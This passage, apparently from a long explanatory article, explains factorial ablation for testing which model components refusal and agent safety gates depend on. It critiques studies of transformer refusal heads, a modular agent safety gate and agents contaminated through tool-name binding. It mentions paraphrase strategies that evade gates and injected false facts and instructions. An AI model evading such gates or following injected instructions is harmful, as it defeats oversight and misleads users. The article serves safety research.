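# Factorial ablation as a causal test of which components a model's alignment behaviour depends on

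## What ablation and factorial designs measure

An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables one part of a system and measures how the system's behaviour changes. In AI safety, the behaviour is often refusal, where a chat model declines to help a user with something dangerous. If a model refuses 95% of such requests, but only 20% after researchers disable one part of it, then its refusals depended on that part in some way. It is harder to tell how, because parts of a model can substitute for one another or work only in combination. A factorial ablation measures these joint effects by disabling several parts in every combination, or in a planned selection of combinations.

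Here, a component is any part of a system or its training that an experiment can switch on or off, such as a separate safety filter, a body of training data or a choice of architecture. Many of the components researchers ablate are inside the network itself.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, the network turns the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities.

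Attention heads move information between tokens, so a head can copy something about an earlier word to a later position. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 144 heads. The other main components are multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons, which process one token at a time. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream.

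Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that single neurons are often poor units of study because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also work with directions. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies, such as how harmful a request looks. It doesn't belong to any particular head or neuron, and many may contribute to it.

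Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so information can always travel around an ablated component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this route the bypass in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Removing an attention head leaves its bypass in place, and the effect on the output depends on the information the bypass carries.

### Ways to ablate a component

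Later layers expect some value from every component, so an ablation inside a running network is really a replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the usual choices:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the output that the component gave on another prompt, drawn at random.
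- Counterfactual ablation uses the output from a matched prompt that differs only in the detail under study.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can change whether removing a component appears to weaken or strengthen a feature. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* describes an attempt to trace a feature (a direction that an automatic method had picked out) to a single attention head. Zero-ablating the head cut the feature by 57%, while mean-ablating it raised the feature by 7%.

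Li and Janson explain such gaps by separating two kinds of harm. Replacing a component's output deletes whatever information it carried about the prompt. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing: the replacement value may make the network treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it may clash with the other components and produce activations that never occurred in training. Only the deletion tells anyone how much the component mattered. Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant value that does the least damage:

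$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[\,L\big(M_C(X, c),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $X$, $M_C(X,c)$ is its output with component $C$ held at the value $c$, $D$ is the set of prompts, and $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. A constant carries no information about the individual prompt, so optimal ablation removes all the information $C$ carried about it, and any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. Li and Janson tested the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, most of the damage from the other three methods was extra, since the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% under resample ablation and 33.0% under mean ablation.

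If $D$ contains only harmful requests and the intact model refuses them all, optimal ablation will make a component that controls refusal look unimportant, because the least damaging constant is one that keeps the model refusing. Mean ablation has the same weakness, since a component's average value over harmful requests is typical of a harmful request. Including harmless prompts in $D$ as well makes this error much less likely.

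To ablate a direction, researchers project it out. If $h$ is the activation vector and $r$ is a vector of length one along the direction, then

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

removes the part of $h$ that lies along $r$ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. This is zero ablation confined to one line. Subtracting only a fraction of that part gives a partial ablation, a graded dose.

To ablate a piece of training data or a design choice, researchers have to train a second model without it, and the rest of that model adapts to its absence during training. When they ablate a component of a finished network instead, the other components cannot relearn, though some may still behave differently within the same run because their inputs have changed. The two kinds of experiment can therefore give different results for the same behaviour without either being wrong.

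### Main effects and interactions

The statistician Ronald Fisher named factorial designs and explained the reasons for using them in 1935, after field trials at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station, had used them for decades. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) recounts his argument that experiments on single ingredients cannot show how the ingredients interact, because that requires testing ingredient A both with and without ingredient B.

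In a factorial design, a factor is something the experimenter varies, its levels are the settings it can take, and a cell is one combination of settings. In most ablation studies, each factor is a component with two levels, on and off. Two components, A and B, give four cells. The refusal rate is $y_{11}$ with both on, $y_{01}$ with only A off, $y_{10}$ with only B off, and $y_{00}$ with both off.

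The main effect of A is the change from switching A on, averaged over the two settings of B:

$$\text{main effect of A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{11} - y_{01}) + (y_{10} - y_{00})\big]$$

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of A depends on B, a difference of differences:

$$\text{interaction} = (y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00})$$

Swapping A and B leaves the interaction unchanged, so it is a property of the pair, not of either component. Frank Yates, who worked out much of the arithmetic in the 1930s, halved the interaction so that it would have the same precision as a main effect. Some authors still halve it and others don't, so numbers from different papers may not be directly comparable.

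Two invented examples show what the interaction adds.

| | Both on | A off | B off | Both off | Effect of A, B on | Effect of A, B off | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant parts | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.72 | −0.70 |
| Parts both needed | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | +0.65 |

Either of the redundant parts, A and B, can sustain the behaviour almost unaided. One-at-a-time ablation, which removes each component while leaving the others in place, makes both look unimportant because the loss is only two percentage points for A and three for B. Removing both together causes a loss of 75 points, so researchers can detect the redundancy only by testing the cell with both off.

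When both parts are needed, one-at-a-time ablation overestimates their combined effect. Removing either part lowers the refusal rate by 70 points, and the two losses add up to 140, more than the whole refusal rate. The parts probably work in series, so removing one does nearly all the damage and removing the other as well adds little. A floor effect could produce the same result and needs to be ruled out. If a model refuses about 20% of these requests for reasons unrelated to A or B, the rate can barely fall further after the first ablation, so the small effect of the second is little evidence of how the parts are connected.

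The main effects hardly distinguish the two cases. They are 0.37 and 0.38 for the redundant parts, and 0.375 each for the parts that are both needed. Averaging over the settings of the other factor hides whether the parts are redundant or both needed, which is what a safety researcher would want to know. Jerzy Neyman made a similar complaint about Fisher's designs in 1935. He argued that experimenters usually want the effect of A at a particular setting of B, and that a small experiment can miss a real interaction and produce a main effect quite unlike the effect of A at either setting. Yates replied that nobody had claimed the main effect was the same as the effect at a particular setting, and that only a factorial experiment can detect an interaction. Both points seem right, and for an ablation study they favour publishing the rate in every cell along with the averages.

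The sign of an interaction also depends on the outcome measured. With refusal rates, as in the table, redundancy gives a negative interaction. Many interpretability papers instead measure the damage from an ablation, which flips the sign. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results, which use damage, a positive interaction between two heads means that each matters more once the other is removed. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) also measures damage, and accordingly interprets a negative interaction as a sign that two interventions affect overlapping functions.

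Each added component doubles the number of combinations, so large studies often run only a fraction of them. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), for example, runs 16 of 32. Running only a fraction causes aliasing, which makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

### An interaction depends on the scale

A third invented model has a refusal rate of 0.90 with both parts on, 0.70 with either one off, and 0.377 with both off. Switching A on adds 20 percentage points when B is on and 32.3 when B is off, so the interaction is −0.123 and the parts look somewhat redundant.

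Expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying, the same four rates are 2.20, 0.85, 0.85 and −0.50. Switching on either A or B adds 1.35, whether the other is on or off. The interaction disappears on this scale, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

A change of scale can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose the refusal rates are 0.99 with both components on, 0.90 with A off, 0.60 with B off and 0.40 with both off. In percentage points, A adds less when B is on (9 points against 20), so the interaction is negative. In odds, the interaction is positive, because A multiplies the odds of refusal by 11 when B is on and by only 2.25 when B is off. Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. A review of research on developmental disorders, *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*,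 warns that the direction of an interaction can change with the scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. So the claim that two components "interact" is not very informative without a stated scale.

The right scale depends on the question. Probabilities suit the question of how many harmful requests will get through, since each percentage point is a fixed number of requests. For questions about mechanism, there is a case for log-odds or logits, because components add their outputs together in the residual stream and only the final conversion to probabilities compresses differences near 0 and 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and its bypass is zero when everything downstream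 is additive in their contributions. But later layers are not additive in general, and a refusal rate over many prompts is not the logit of any one of them, so log-odds are better reported alongside probabilities than alone.

Some interactions keep their sign when the scale changes. In log-odds, the redundant pair still has a negative interaction, about −3.5, and the pair that is jointly needed still has a positive one, about +3.8. An effect that changes direction is more robust still, because no rescaling that preserves order can turn a gain into a loss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report one in GPT-2 small, on the same name-completion task that Li and Janson used. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads as the circuit for the task, meaning the set of components that carries it out. Ablating the remaining heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.44 logits when those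 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when they were already ablated.

### Necessity, sufficiency and controls

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour. It is sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour where the behaviour was missing. The table of invented rates shows that a component can be close to one without being the other. Neither redundant component is necessary, since refusals stay above 90% without it, but each is nearly sufficient, since restoring A alone to the model with both off raises refusals from 20% to 92%. When both components are needed, each is close to necessary but far from sufficient, since restoring A alone raises refusals by only five points.

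A component is sufficient for a behaviour only in combination with the other components present. For example, adding a refusal direction to a model's activations produces refusals only because the rest of the network turns that direction into words.

The removal test compares cells in which the other part is on, and the addition test compares cells in which it is off, so the difference between their results is the interaction. The same holds when the "other part" is the rest of the network. Researchers often test a head by patching, which means copying its activation from one run of the model into another. Pasting the head's activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on a normal prompt is a removal test, and the reverse is an addition test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two results differ by exactly the interaction between the head and the rest of the network. On a grammar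 task in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ in a single word, the two tests gave almost identical rankings of the heads (a rank correlation of 0.996). On the name-completion task in the larger GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differ more, the correlation fell to 0.15, so the two tests may give very different lists of "the most important heads".

Neither test means much without a control ablation, which is an ablation of similar size on a random or irrelevant component. Any large enough ablation changes behaviour. A model that produces gibberish no longer refuses anything, but an automatic grader might count the gibberish as a refusal because it contains no harmful help. If removing ten chosen heads cuts refusals from 95% to 30%, and removing ten random heads cuts them to 40%, most of the apparent effect is general damage. Measuring an unrelated ability, such as answering ordinary questions,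 helps show whether the model still works.

Factorial ablations also need controls for the combined cells, where both components are off. A network may tolerate losing one component but fail after losing two, even if the two are unrelated, and this would look just like redundancy. The matching control removes two irrelevant components together, and the interaction between the components under study is convincing to the extent that it exceeds the interaction between the irrelevant ones. An apparent interaction could also be due to chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that researchers usually summarise such experiments by a single estimate, which leaves it unclear whether a reported effect is stable or comes from a limited sample.

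### What an intervention licenses

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder to sort claims about a model's internals by the kind of evidence each needs. Their running example is refusal.

The lowest rung is association. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the layer contains information about refusal, but it may not compute refusal, and the model may not use that information. An earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal.

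Ablation belongs on the middle rung, intervention. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher may claim that the intervention has a causal effect on refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that refusal depends only on that component, because other mechanisms may also produce it. It also doesn't show that the finding will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

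The top rung covers counterfactual questions about a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that got past its defences. Joshi and colleagues place strict necessity here because it means that, for a particular input, the output would have been different without the component. Ablation studies normally report averages over many prompts, so "necessary" in such a study means only that removing the component stops the behaviour on average, for that set of prompts and that ablation method.

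Unlike a patient, a neural network can be run again on the same prompt with a component removed. If the model is deterministic and the edit is precisely described, the rerun shows what that edit does to that prompt, so I think it goes some way towards settling the single case. It gives much less support to the looser claim that the output would have been different "without the component", because zero, mean and optimal ablation each remove the component in a different way. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires a statement of what stays fixed while the component changes, which patching alone doesn't supply. They list as an open question when patching and a true counterfactual coincide in a transformer.

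A factorial design still measures the effects of interventions, but it tests more combinations of them. By removing components A and B together, researchers can discover that B was an alternative route to the same behaviour, which removing A alone could not have shown. They still learn nothing about routes they did not ablate. An interaction between A and B describes how their effects on the outcome combine, and does not by itself identify a mechanism. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* cautions that its factorial contrasts do not divide a model into independent mechanisms. The *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* guideline similarly notes that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model of disease points to a particular biological mechanism.

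Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure is approximate because it depends on judgements about what verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" imply. For the redundant parts in the table, assuming the controls showed no problems, the evidence would support saying that, on these prompts and with this method of ablation, removing A and B together cut refusals from 95% to 20%, while removing either alone cut them by at most three points. Calling B "the backup for A" would need further evidence about what each part computes.

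## A safety gate in a modular agent

The easiest components to ablate are those built as separate software. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. Some agents have a safety gate, a program that checks each action the model proposes and blocks those it classifies as harmful before they reach the tools. Researchers can ablate the gate by changing a setting. They don't have to choose a replacement value, as they do for an attention head, because the agent can run without the gate.

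Matija Ludvig tested a gate of this kind in *Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI* (2026), a preprint that uses the name "factorial ablation" for tests of alignment mechanisms. Ludvig self-published it on Zenodo, an open repository without peer review. In the gate, a sentence encoder (a small neural network with 23 million parameters) turns a sentence into a vector, and three linear classifiers compute scores from that vector.

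The experiment crosses three gate types, two temptation generators and two ledger states, which gives 12 cells. A fourth gate type, a sham gate, brings the total to 16. Ludvig ran 11,700 trials, or about 730 per cell if they were spread evenly.

The abstract names the factors but doesn't define their levels, so these descriptions are based mainly on the names. Gate type is presumably the choice of program that stands between the agent and its actions, with the learned gate (Ludvig's "normative gate") as one option. The temptation generator probably produces situations where the agent could gain by breaking a rule. The ledger is a running record, most likely of what the agent has done or committed to.

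Researchers have good reason to cross a gate with a record of past actions, because the two may interact. An agent whose record shows several blocked attempts might reword the next one to get it past the gate, while an agent with an empty record would not. Researchers who removed the gate only from agents with empty records would miss this interaction.

### What a sham gate rules out

A sham gate takes the real gate's place in the agent but doesn't do its job, like a placebo. It serves the same purpose as a control ablation when researchers add a component instead of removing one. Without it, they can't tell whether the agent behaved better because the gate classified actions correctly or just because the agent had a gate.

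Researchers can build a sham gate in at least two ways, and each rules out a different explanation. One kind runs the same steps as the real gate, with the same delay and the same messages to the model, but approves every action. It tests whether the extra step alone changes the model's behaviour. For example, a model might act more cautiously after receiving a message that its action is under review.

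Another kind blocks actions at random, as often as the real gate does. Suppose that half of all trials end in a violation when there is no gate, and that a real gate blocks 40% of actions and cuts violations to 5%. A sham that blocked a random 40% would cut them to 30%. So 20 of the 45 points that the real gate seemed to gain would come from the agent simply doing less, and only the other 25 from blocking the right actions. (These numbers are invented.)

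The abstract doesn't specify which kind of sham gate Ludvig used. With either kind, the important comparison is between the real gate and the sham, and the 4×2×2 design allows it under all four combinations of temptation and ledger. Ludvig's earlier version, with 9,100 trials, used the 3×2×2 design, and its abstract doesn't mention a sham gate.

### Requests without trigger words

A sham gate can't reveal whether the real gate and the test share a flaw. Suppose the harmful requests in a test all contain words like "steal" or "bomb", and the gate looks for those words. The gate will score almost perfectly, but only because the researcher used the same word list twice. Ludvig calls this problem keyword circularity.

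To guard against it, Ludvig used 500 paraphrases based on five strategies for evading detection. On trials with no trigger words, the learned gate scored 88.4% and a regular expression, which matches fixed text patterns, scored 0%. The 0% was nearly guaranteed, because the regular expression searches for trigger words and these texts had none. It is useful mainly as a check that the paraphrases contained no trigger words. The 88.4% is more informative, because the learned gate must have been responding to something other than the listed words. The gate may still have relied on fairly superficial cues, since a sentence encoder gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings. The reported kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.84, which suggests that the labels were consistent.

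Ludvig also reports that the gate's recall, the share of harmful items it catches, was 99.4% on 720 unseen items from HarmBench, AdvBench and SimpleSafetyTests, three standard collections of harmful requests. The earlier version gave separate figures of 99.5%, 99.4% and 93.0% for the three collections, so either the gate improved or its recall on SimpleSafetyTests is still lower than the combined figure. A gate that blocked everything would have 100% recall, so judging the gate also requires its false-alarm rate. A test that uses harmful requests without trigger words would naturally also include harmless requests that contain them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

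Keyword matching can spoil the scoring of an experiment too. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) contaminated agents with false facts, unwanted preferences or bad instructions. One false fact was that the capital of France is Lyon. A keyword detector counted any reply containing "Lyon" as contaminated, so it also flagged models that corrected the mistake. On scenarios with false facts, the detector had a false-positive rate of 83% when Wang checked it against a language model judge, so Wang used the judge's labels for the ablation.

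### What a partial eta squared of 0.924 means

Ludvig calls the normative gate the dominant factor on the strength of a partial eta squared of 0.924. This statistic compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that the experiment leaves unexplained:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

$SS$ stands for sum of squares. In a balanced design, $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the sum, over all trials, of the squared difference between the average for that trial's gate type and the overall average. $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between each trial's result and the average of its cell. A value of 0.924 means that the gate accounted for about 12 times as much variation as was left unexplained (0.924 divided by 0.076).

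The 92.4% figure is the gate's share of the variation in the results after excluding variation due to temptation, ledger and the interactions. It is not the percentage of violations the gate stopped, or the gate's share of all the variation. Each factor has its own denominator, so the values for several factors can add up to more than 100%.

Software pushes the statistic towards 1. In a trial with human patients, people who receive the same treatment respond differently, and these differences make up $SS_{\text{error}}$. A program with fixed settings may return nearly the same result every time, so $SS_{\text{error}}$ is close to zero and even a trivial effect can dominate the ratio. Two invented experiments, each comparing gate on with gate off in equal numbers of trials, both give a partial eta squared of about 0.92:

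- The gate raises the share of trials without a violation from 2% to 98%.
- The gate lowers a risk score from 0.52 to 0.50, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.003.

The gate greatly changes the agent's behaviour in the first example but may make no practical difference in the second. The abstract gives only the ratio, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to Ludvig's without the rates in each cell.

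The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹⁰, adds little. If all 11,700 trials went into the 16-cell analysis and were independent, even a partial eta squared of about 0.004 would have produced it.

Whether a factor is "dominant" also depends on the levels the experimenter chose for the other factors. Two temptation generators of similar strength will make temptation look unimportant, even if a stronger one would have had a large effect. If 0.924 is the value for gate type as a whole, it combines every difference among the gates, including any between a keyword gate and no gate. The contrast between the learned gate and the sham would be a better summary.

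### Cells stuck at zero

When a component has a very large effect, it can hide the effects of the others. Wang's study of contaminated agents includes a 2×2×2 ablation in which this happened. The agents in it call tools by name, and Wang switched three mechanisms on and off:

- Name binding connects a tool's name to the code that runs when the agent calls it. An attacker can register bad code under a trusted name.
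- Event triggering activates that code when something happens in the system, such as an error, without a request from the user.
- Propagation carries the effect into other sessions or to other agents.

Wang ran four scenarios with five random seeds in every cell, on two models, and measured the share of runs in which the reply reflected the injected content.

| Mechanisms switched on | Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | Llama-3.1-8B |
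|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Event triggering | 0% | 0% |
| Propagation | 0% | 0% |
| Event triggering and propagation | 0% | 0% |
| Name binding | 95% | 45% |
| Name binding and event triggering | 100% | 50% |
| Name binding and propagation | 70% | 50% |
| All three | 72% | 50% |

All four cells without name binding are at the floor. Wang acknowledges that this is partly by construction, because the contamination entered through name binding and couldn't enter with it switched off. With nothing to trigger or propagate, those cells provide no evidence about whether event triggering and propagation interact.

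The other four cells could in principle show an interaction between event triggering and propagation, but only for agents with name binding on. On Gemini, event triggering added 5 points without propagation and 2 points with it, so the interaction is −3 points. On Llama it is −5. With about 20 runs per cell, the standard errors are roughly 15 points on Gemini and 22 on Llama even if every run was independent, so the data are compatible with a sizeable interaction in either direction. The 5-point rise on Gemini arose only because one run had no valid label. Both cells had 19 contaminated runs, out of 20 without event triggering and 19 with it.

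If all eight cells had been analysed together, a standard regression would have treated the four zeros, which have no spread, as precise evidence that event triggering and propagation don't interact. Averaging over the two settings of name binding would also have halved any real interaction. Wang didn't fit interaction terms and calls the question open. Earlier versions of the paper reported an interaction statistic from a different factorial experiment, on uncontaminated agents, but Wang withdrew it because the data from the individual runs are not public.

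The zeros also inflate the size of the main effect. Wang reports a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups) of 3.26 for name binding on Gemini. If the runs without name binding had varied as much as the runs with it, the same difference would have given a d of about 2.3.

A better design would keep the outcome above its minimum when the main component is off. Wang describes another route for contamination, through the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Adding this route to every cell might have left some contamination for the other two mechanisms to act on. Ludvig's design faces the same risk. If the learned gate stops nearly every violation, only the cells with weaker gates or no gate can show whether temptation or ledger state matters.

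### Trials and systems

Ludvig's 11,700 trials are repeated runs of a small number of programs, not 11,700 independent systems. The earlier version used a single testbed, EVE, and trials in one testbed share code, a gate and probably many scenarios. If a program always returns the same answer to the same input, running it again on that input adds no information.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

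$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials, $m$ is the number per scenario, and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials of the same scenario. If 11,700 trials came from 100 scenarios with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 200 independent trials. With a correlation of 1, they would be equivalent to 100.

Wang's results seem to contain a real example. Wang compared seven defences on GPT-4o-mini, running each one 25 times on each of four scenarios. For six of the seven, the contamination rate was exactly 25%, 50% or 75%. This would be expected if each scenario came out the same way in all 25 runs, which would mean there were effectively four observations per defence, not 100. For a rate of 75%, Wang gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 82%. The same formula with four observations gives roughly 30% to 95%.

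Testing more scenarios would help show how this agent behaves in new situations, but researchers have to test other agents to learn whether a result holds for them. Ludvig reports validating the method on four architectures, three modular and one not, so the sample size for that second question is four. The four include two replications in which Ludvig took no part. The abstract doesn't identify who ran the replications or give their results separately.

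The non-modular architecture is a harder test of this claim than the three modular ones, because a filter that blocks harmful text in one agent will probably block it in any agent that has the filter in the same place. The abstract gives no separate result for the non-modular architecture, and "validated" could mean several things in that case. The researchers may have added a gate from outside, which would make that part of the system modular. They may have ablated something inside the model. Or they may have found no separable mechanism, which could still count as a success for a method meant to detect whether one exists.

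A replication is more useful when it reports where a finding stops holding. Dotsinski and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, retested an attention-head ablation from earlier work on how models choose between a fact learned in training and a contradictory statement in the prompt. They found that the ablation didn't work for subject areas that were rare in the original dataset, and that how well it worked depended on the architecture, the wording of the prompt and the task. Readers can use these results to see where to be careful with the ablation, but they can't learn this about Ludvig's method from the statement that it was validated on four architectures.

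### Separable by construction

The main objection to Ludvig's demonstration is that the result was built into the agent's design. An engineer who writes a gate as a separate module already knows that it can be switched off and that the agent will then lose whatever protection it gave. The 11,700 trials therefore seem to confirm a known feature of the design more than they reveal how alignment works.

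Ludvig replies that the preprint's contribution is its method of measurement, not the robustness of the gate. The distinction matters because people and automated attacks trying to evade the gate succeeded in anywhere from just under half to more than nine in ten attempts.

The reply is partly convincing. A gate that is separate in the code may not have a separate effect on behaviour. The underlying model may already refuse the same requests, making the gate redundant, or the gate may help only when the ledger is in a certain state. Companies that sell agents with safety gates ought to know whether either is true of their products, and a factorial test with a sham gate is a sensible way to find out. It also makes sense to try a new method on a case where the answer is known. If the method had failed to detect a known gate, nobody should use it to look for a hidden one.

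But passing an easy test doesn't show that a method will pass a hard one, and most of what people call alignment is not in a separate module. The method also combines techniques that already existed, namely factorial designs, sham controls and paraphrase tests. Ludvig seems to have narrowed the claim over time. The earlier abstract presents a method for "autonomous AI systems" that can determine whether a mechanism is necessary and sufficient for resistance. The later one limits the method to systems "with modular safety components" and doesn't mention necessity or sufficiency. The narrower claim is easier to defend. Removing the gate can show that resistance to a particular set of temptations depends on it, but the evasion results show that the gate is not sufficient against a determined attacker.

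A gate that a model learns in training is much harder to find and remove. *How Alignment Routes*, a study of twelve models from six laboratories, describes attention heads in the middle layers that respond to sensitive content and activate heads in later layers, which push the output towards refusal. The gate is a single head in the smaller models and a band of heads across neighbouring layers in the larger ones, and the particular heads differ between laboratories. Because the gate contributes less than 1% of the direct push towards the output, a search for the heads with the most direct influence would probably miss it. The researchers identified it by swapping activations between prompts and confirmed with further ablations that refusal depends on it.

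Ablating one head at a time became less useful as the models grew. In the largest, with 72 billion parameters, the effect was up to 58 times weaker, and the method missed gates that swapping activations had identified. Failing to find a gate by ablating single heads in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

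## Five design changes in a small language model

Each combination of training choices needs its own training run, because an operator can't switch those choices off in a trained model the way they can switch off a separate safety gate in a running agent. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Biswa Sengupta of JPMorgan Chase trained small language models with different combinations of five design changes. The study measures prediction loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, so it provides no evidence about alignment. This report includes the study because Sengupta reports the whole design and every contrast from both sets of runs, so a reader can check each step.

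The baseline is an eight-layer transformer with about 51 million parameters, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Each change has a letter:

- G adds a gate that can scale down the output of each attention layer. (It has nothing to do with safety gates.)
- M uses Muon, a newer optimiser, to update most of the weights. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training.
- S adds extra normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size.
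- E replaces the MLPs in seven layers with a mixture of experts. Each of these layers has 32 small networks, and the model uses three of them for any one token, plus a shared one that always runs.
- H is a hybrid. It replaces attention in six layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token.

### Choosing 16 of the 32 combinations

Five switches have 32 combinations. Sengupta trained 16 of them and repeated each with a second random seed. To pick the 16, write $x = +1$ for a switch that is on and $x = -1$ for one that is off, and keep the combinations that satisfy

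$$x_G\,x_M\,x_S\,x_E\,x_H = +1.$$

The product is positive when an even number of switches are off, so the selected half contains five models with one change, ten with three, and one with all five. Statisticians write the rule as I = GMSEH, where I stands for a column of +1s.

Under this rule, G is on exactly when an even number of the other four switches are on. Comparing models with and without the gate is therefore the same as comparing models that have an even number of the other changes with models that have an odd number. That comparison also estimates MSEH, the four-way interaction between the other changes, so the result is the sum of the gate's effect and that interaction. Data from the 16 models cannot separate the two.

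Multiplying the rule by any effect and cancelling the squares shows what that effect is mixed with. The squares cancel because a column of +1s and −1s multiplied by itself gives +1 everywhere. Multiplying by G gives G = MSEH, and multiplying by GM gives GM = SEH.

*The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) grades fractional factorial designs by resolution. At resolution III, main effects are mixed with two-way interactions. At resolution IV, they are not, but two-way interactions are mixed with one another. Sengupta's design has resolution V, so main effects are mixed only with four-way interactions, and two-way interactions only with three-way ones.

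Box and Hunter give a worked example of what aliasing does to an estimate. With eight of the 16 combinations of four factors, the contrast for factors 1 and 2 was −1.6, which was the sum of their interaction and the interaction between factors 3 and 4. In the other eight combinations, one of these two effects has its sign reversed, so adding and subtracting the results separates them. The interaction between factors 1 and 2 was only −0.4, and the interaction between factors 3 and 4 was −1.2.

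Using half the combinations is sensible if the higher-order effects are small. Box and Hunter think they often are when the outcome changes smoothly or the settings behave similarly, and they recommend treating this as a tentative assumption and testing it as results come in. Alignment researchers have a particular reason to be wary of this assumption. If any one of three components can sustain refusal alone, refusals stop only when all three are off, and the three-way interaction contrast is the same size as each main effect. Researchers who assumed that the interaction was negligible would misread the redundancy that the experiment was meant to find.

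### Gains that mostly add up

Loss is in nats per token, and lower is better. A reduction of 0.098 nats means the probability the model gives the correct next token is about 10% higher in geometric mean. The table lists the five main effects and the six largest interactions.

| Contrast | Mixed with | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (experts) | GMSH | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
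| M (Muon) | GSEH | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| H (hybrid) | GMSE | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| S (normalisation) | GMEH | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| G (gate) | MSEH | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |
| M with H | GSE | +0.0106 | +0.0139 | +0.0122 |
| G with M | SEH | +0.0108 | +0.0124 | +0.0116 |
| S with E | GMH | −0.0124 | −0.0099 | −0.0111 |
| M with E | GSH | −0.0094 | −0.0090 | −0.0092 |
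| G with E | MSH | −0.0073 | −0.0063 | −0.0068 |
| G with S | MEH | −0.0063 | −0.0041 | −0.0052 |

Lower loss is better, so a positive interaction here means that each change helps less when the other is present, and a negative one means that each helps more. Sengupta halves the interaction, so +0.0122 for Muon and the hybrid corresponds to a difference of differences of about 0.024. If higher-order effects are negligible, Muon lowers loss by 0.063 nats without the hybrid and by 0.038 with it, while the hybrid lowers loss by 0.049 without Muon and by 0.024 with it.

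Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine, partly because the biggest interaction stays below a practical bound of 0.02 nats even after allowing for noise. That is true only of the halved figure, since the unhalved one is over 0.02. The hybrid would help a builder who already uses Muon only half as much as it would help one who doesn't. "Mostly combine" reasonably describes the experts, whose gain is much larger than any of their interactions, but it is a generous description of the hybrid.

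*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study of what reduced the computing power needed to train language models, found a larger shortfall. It measured the saving from each improvement separately. Multiplying these savings predicted a 21.7-fold total saving over an older type of network, but the combined model's saving was only 7.9-fold.

### The gate alone and the gate on average

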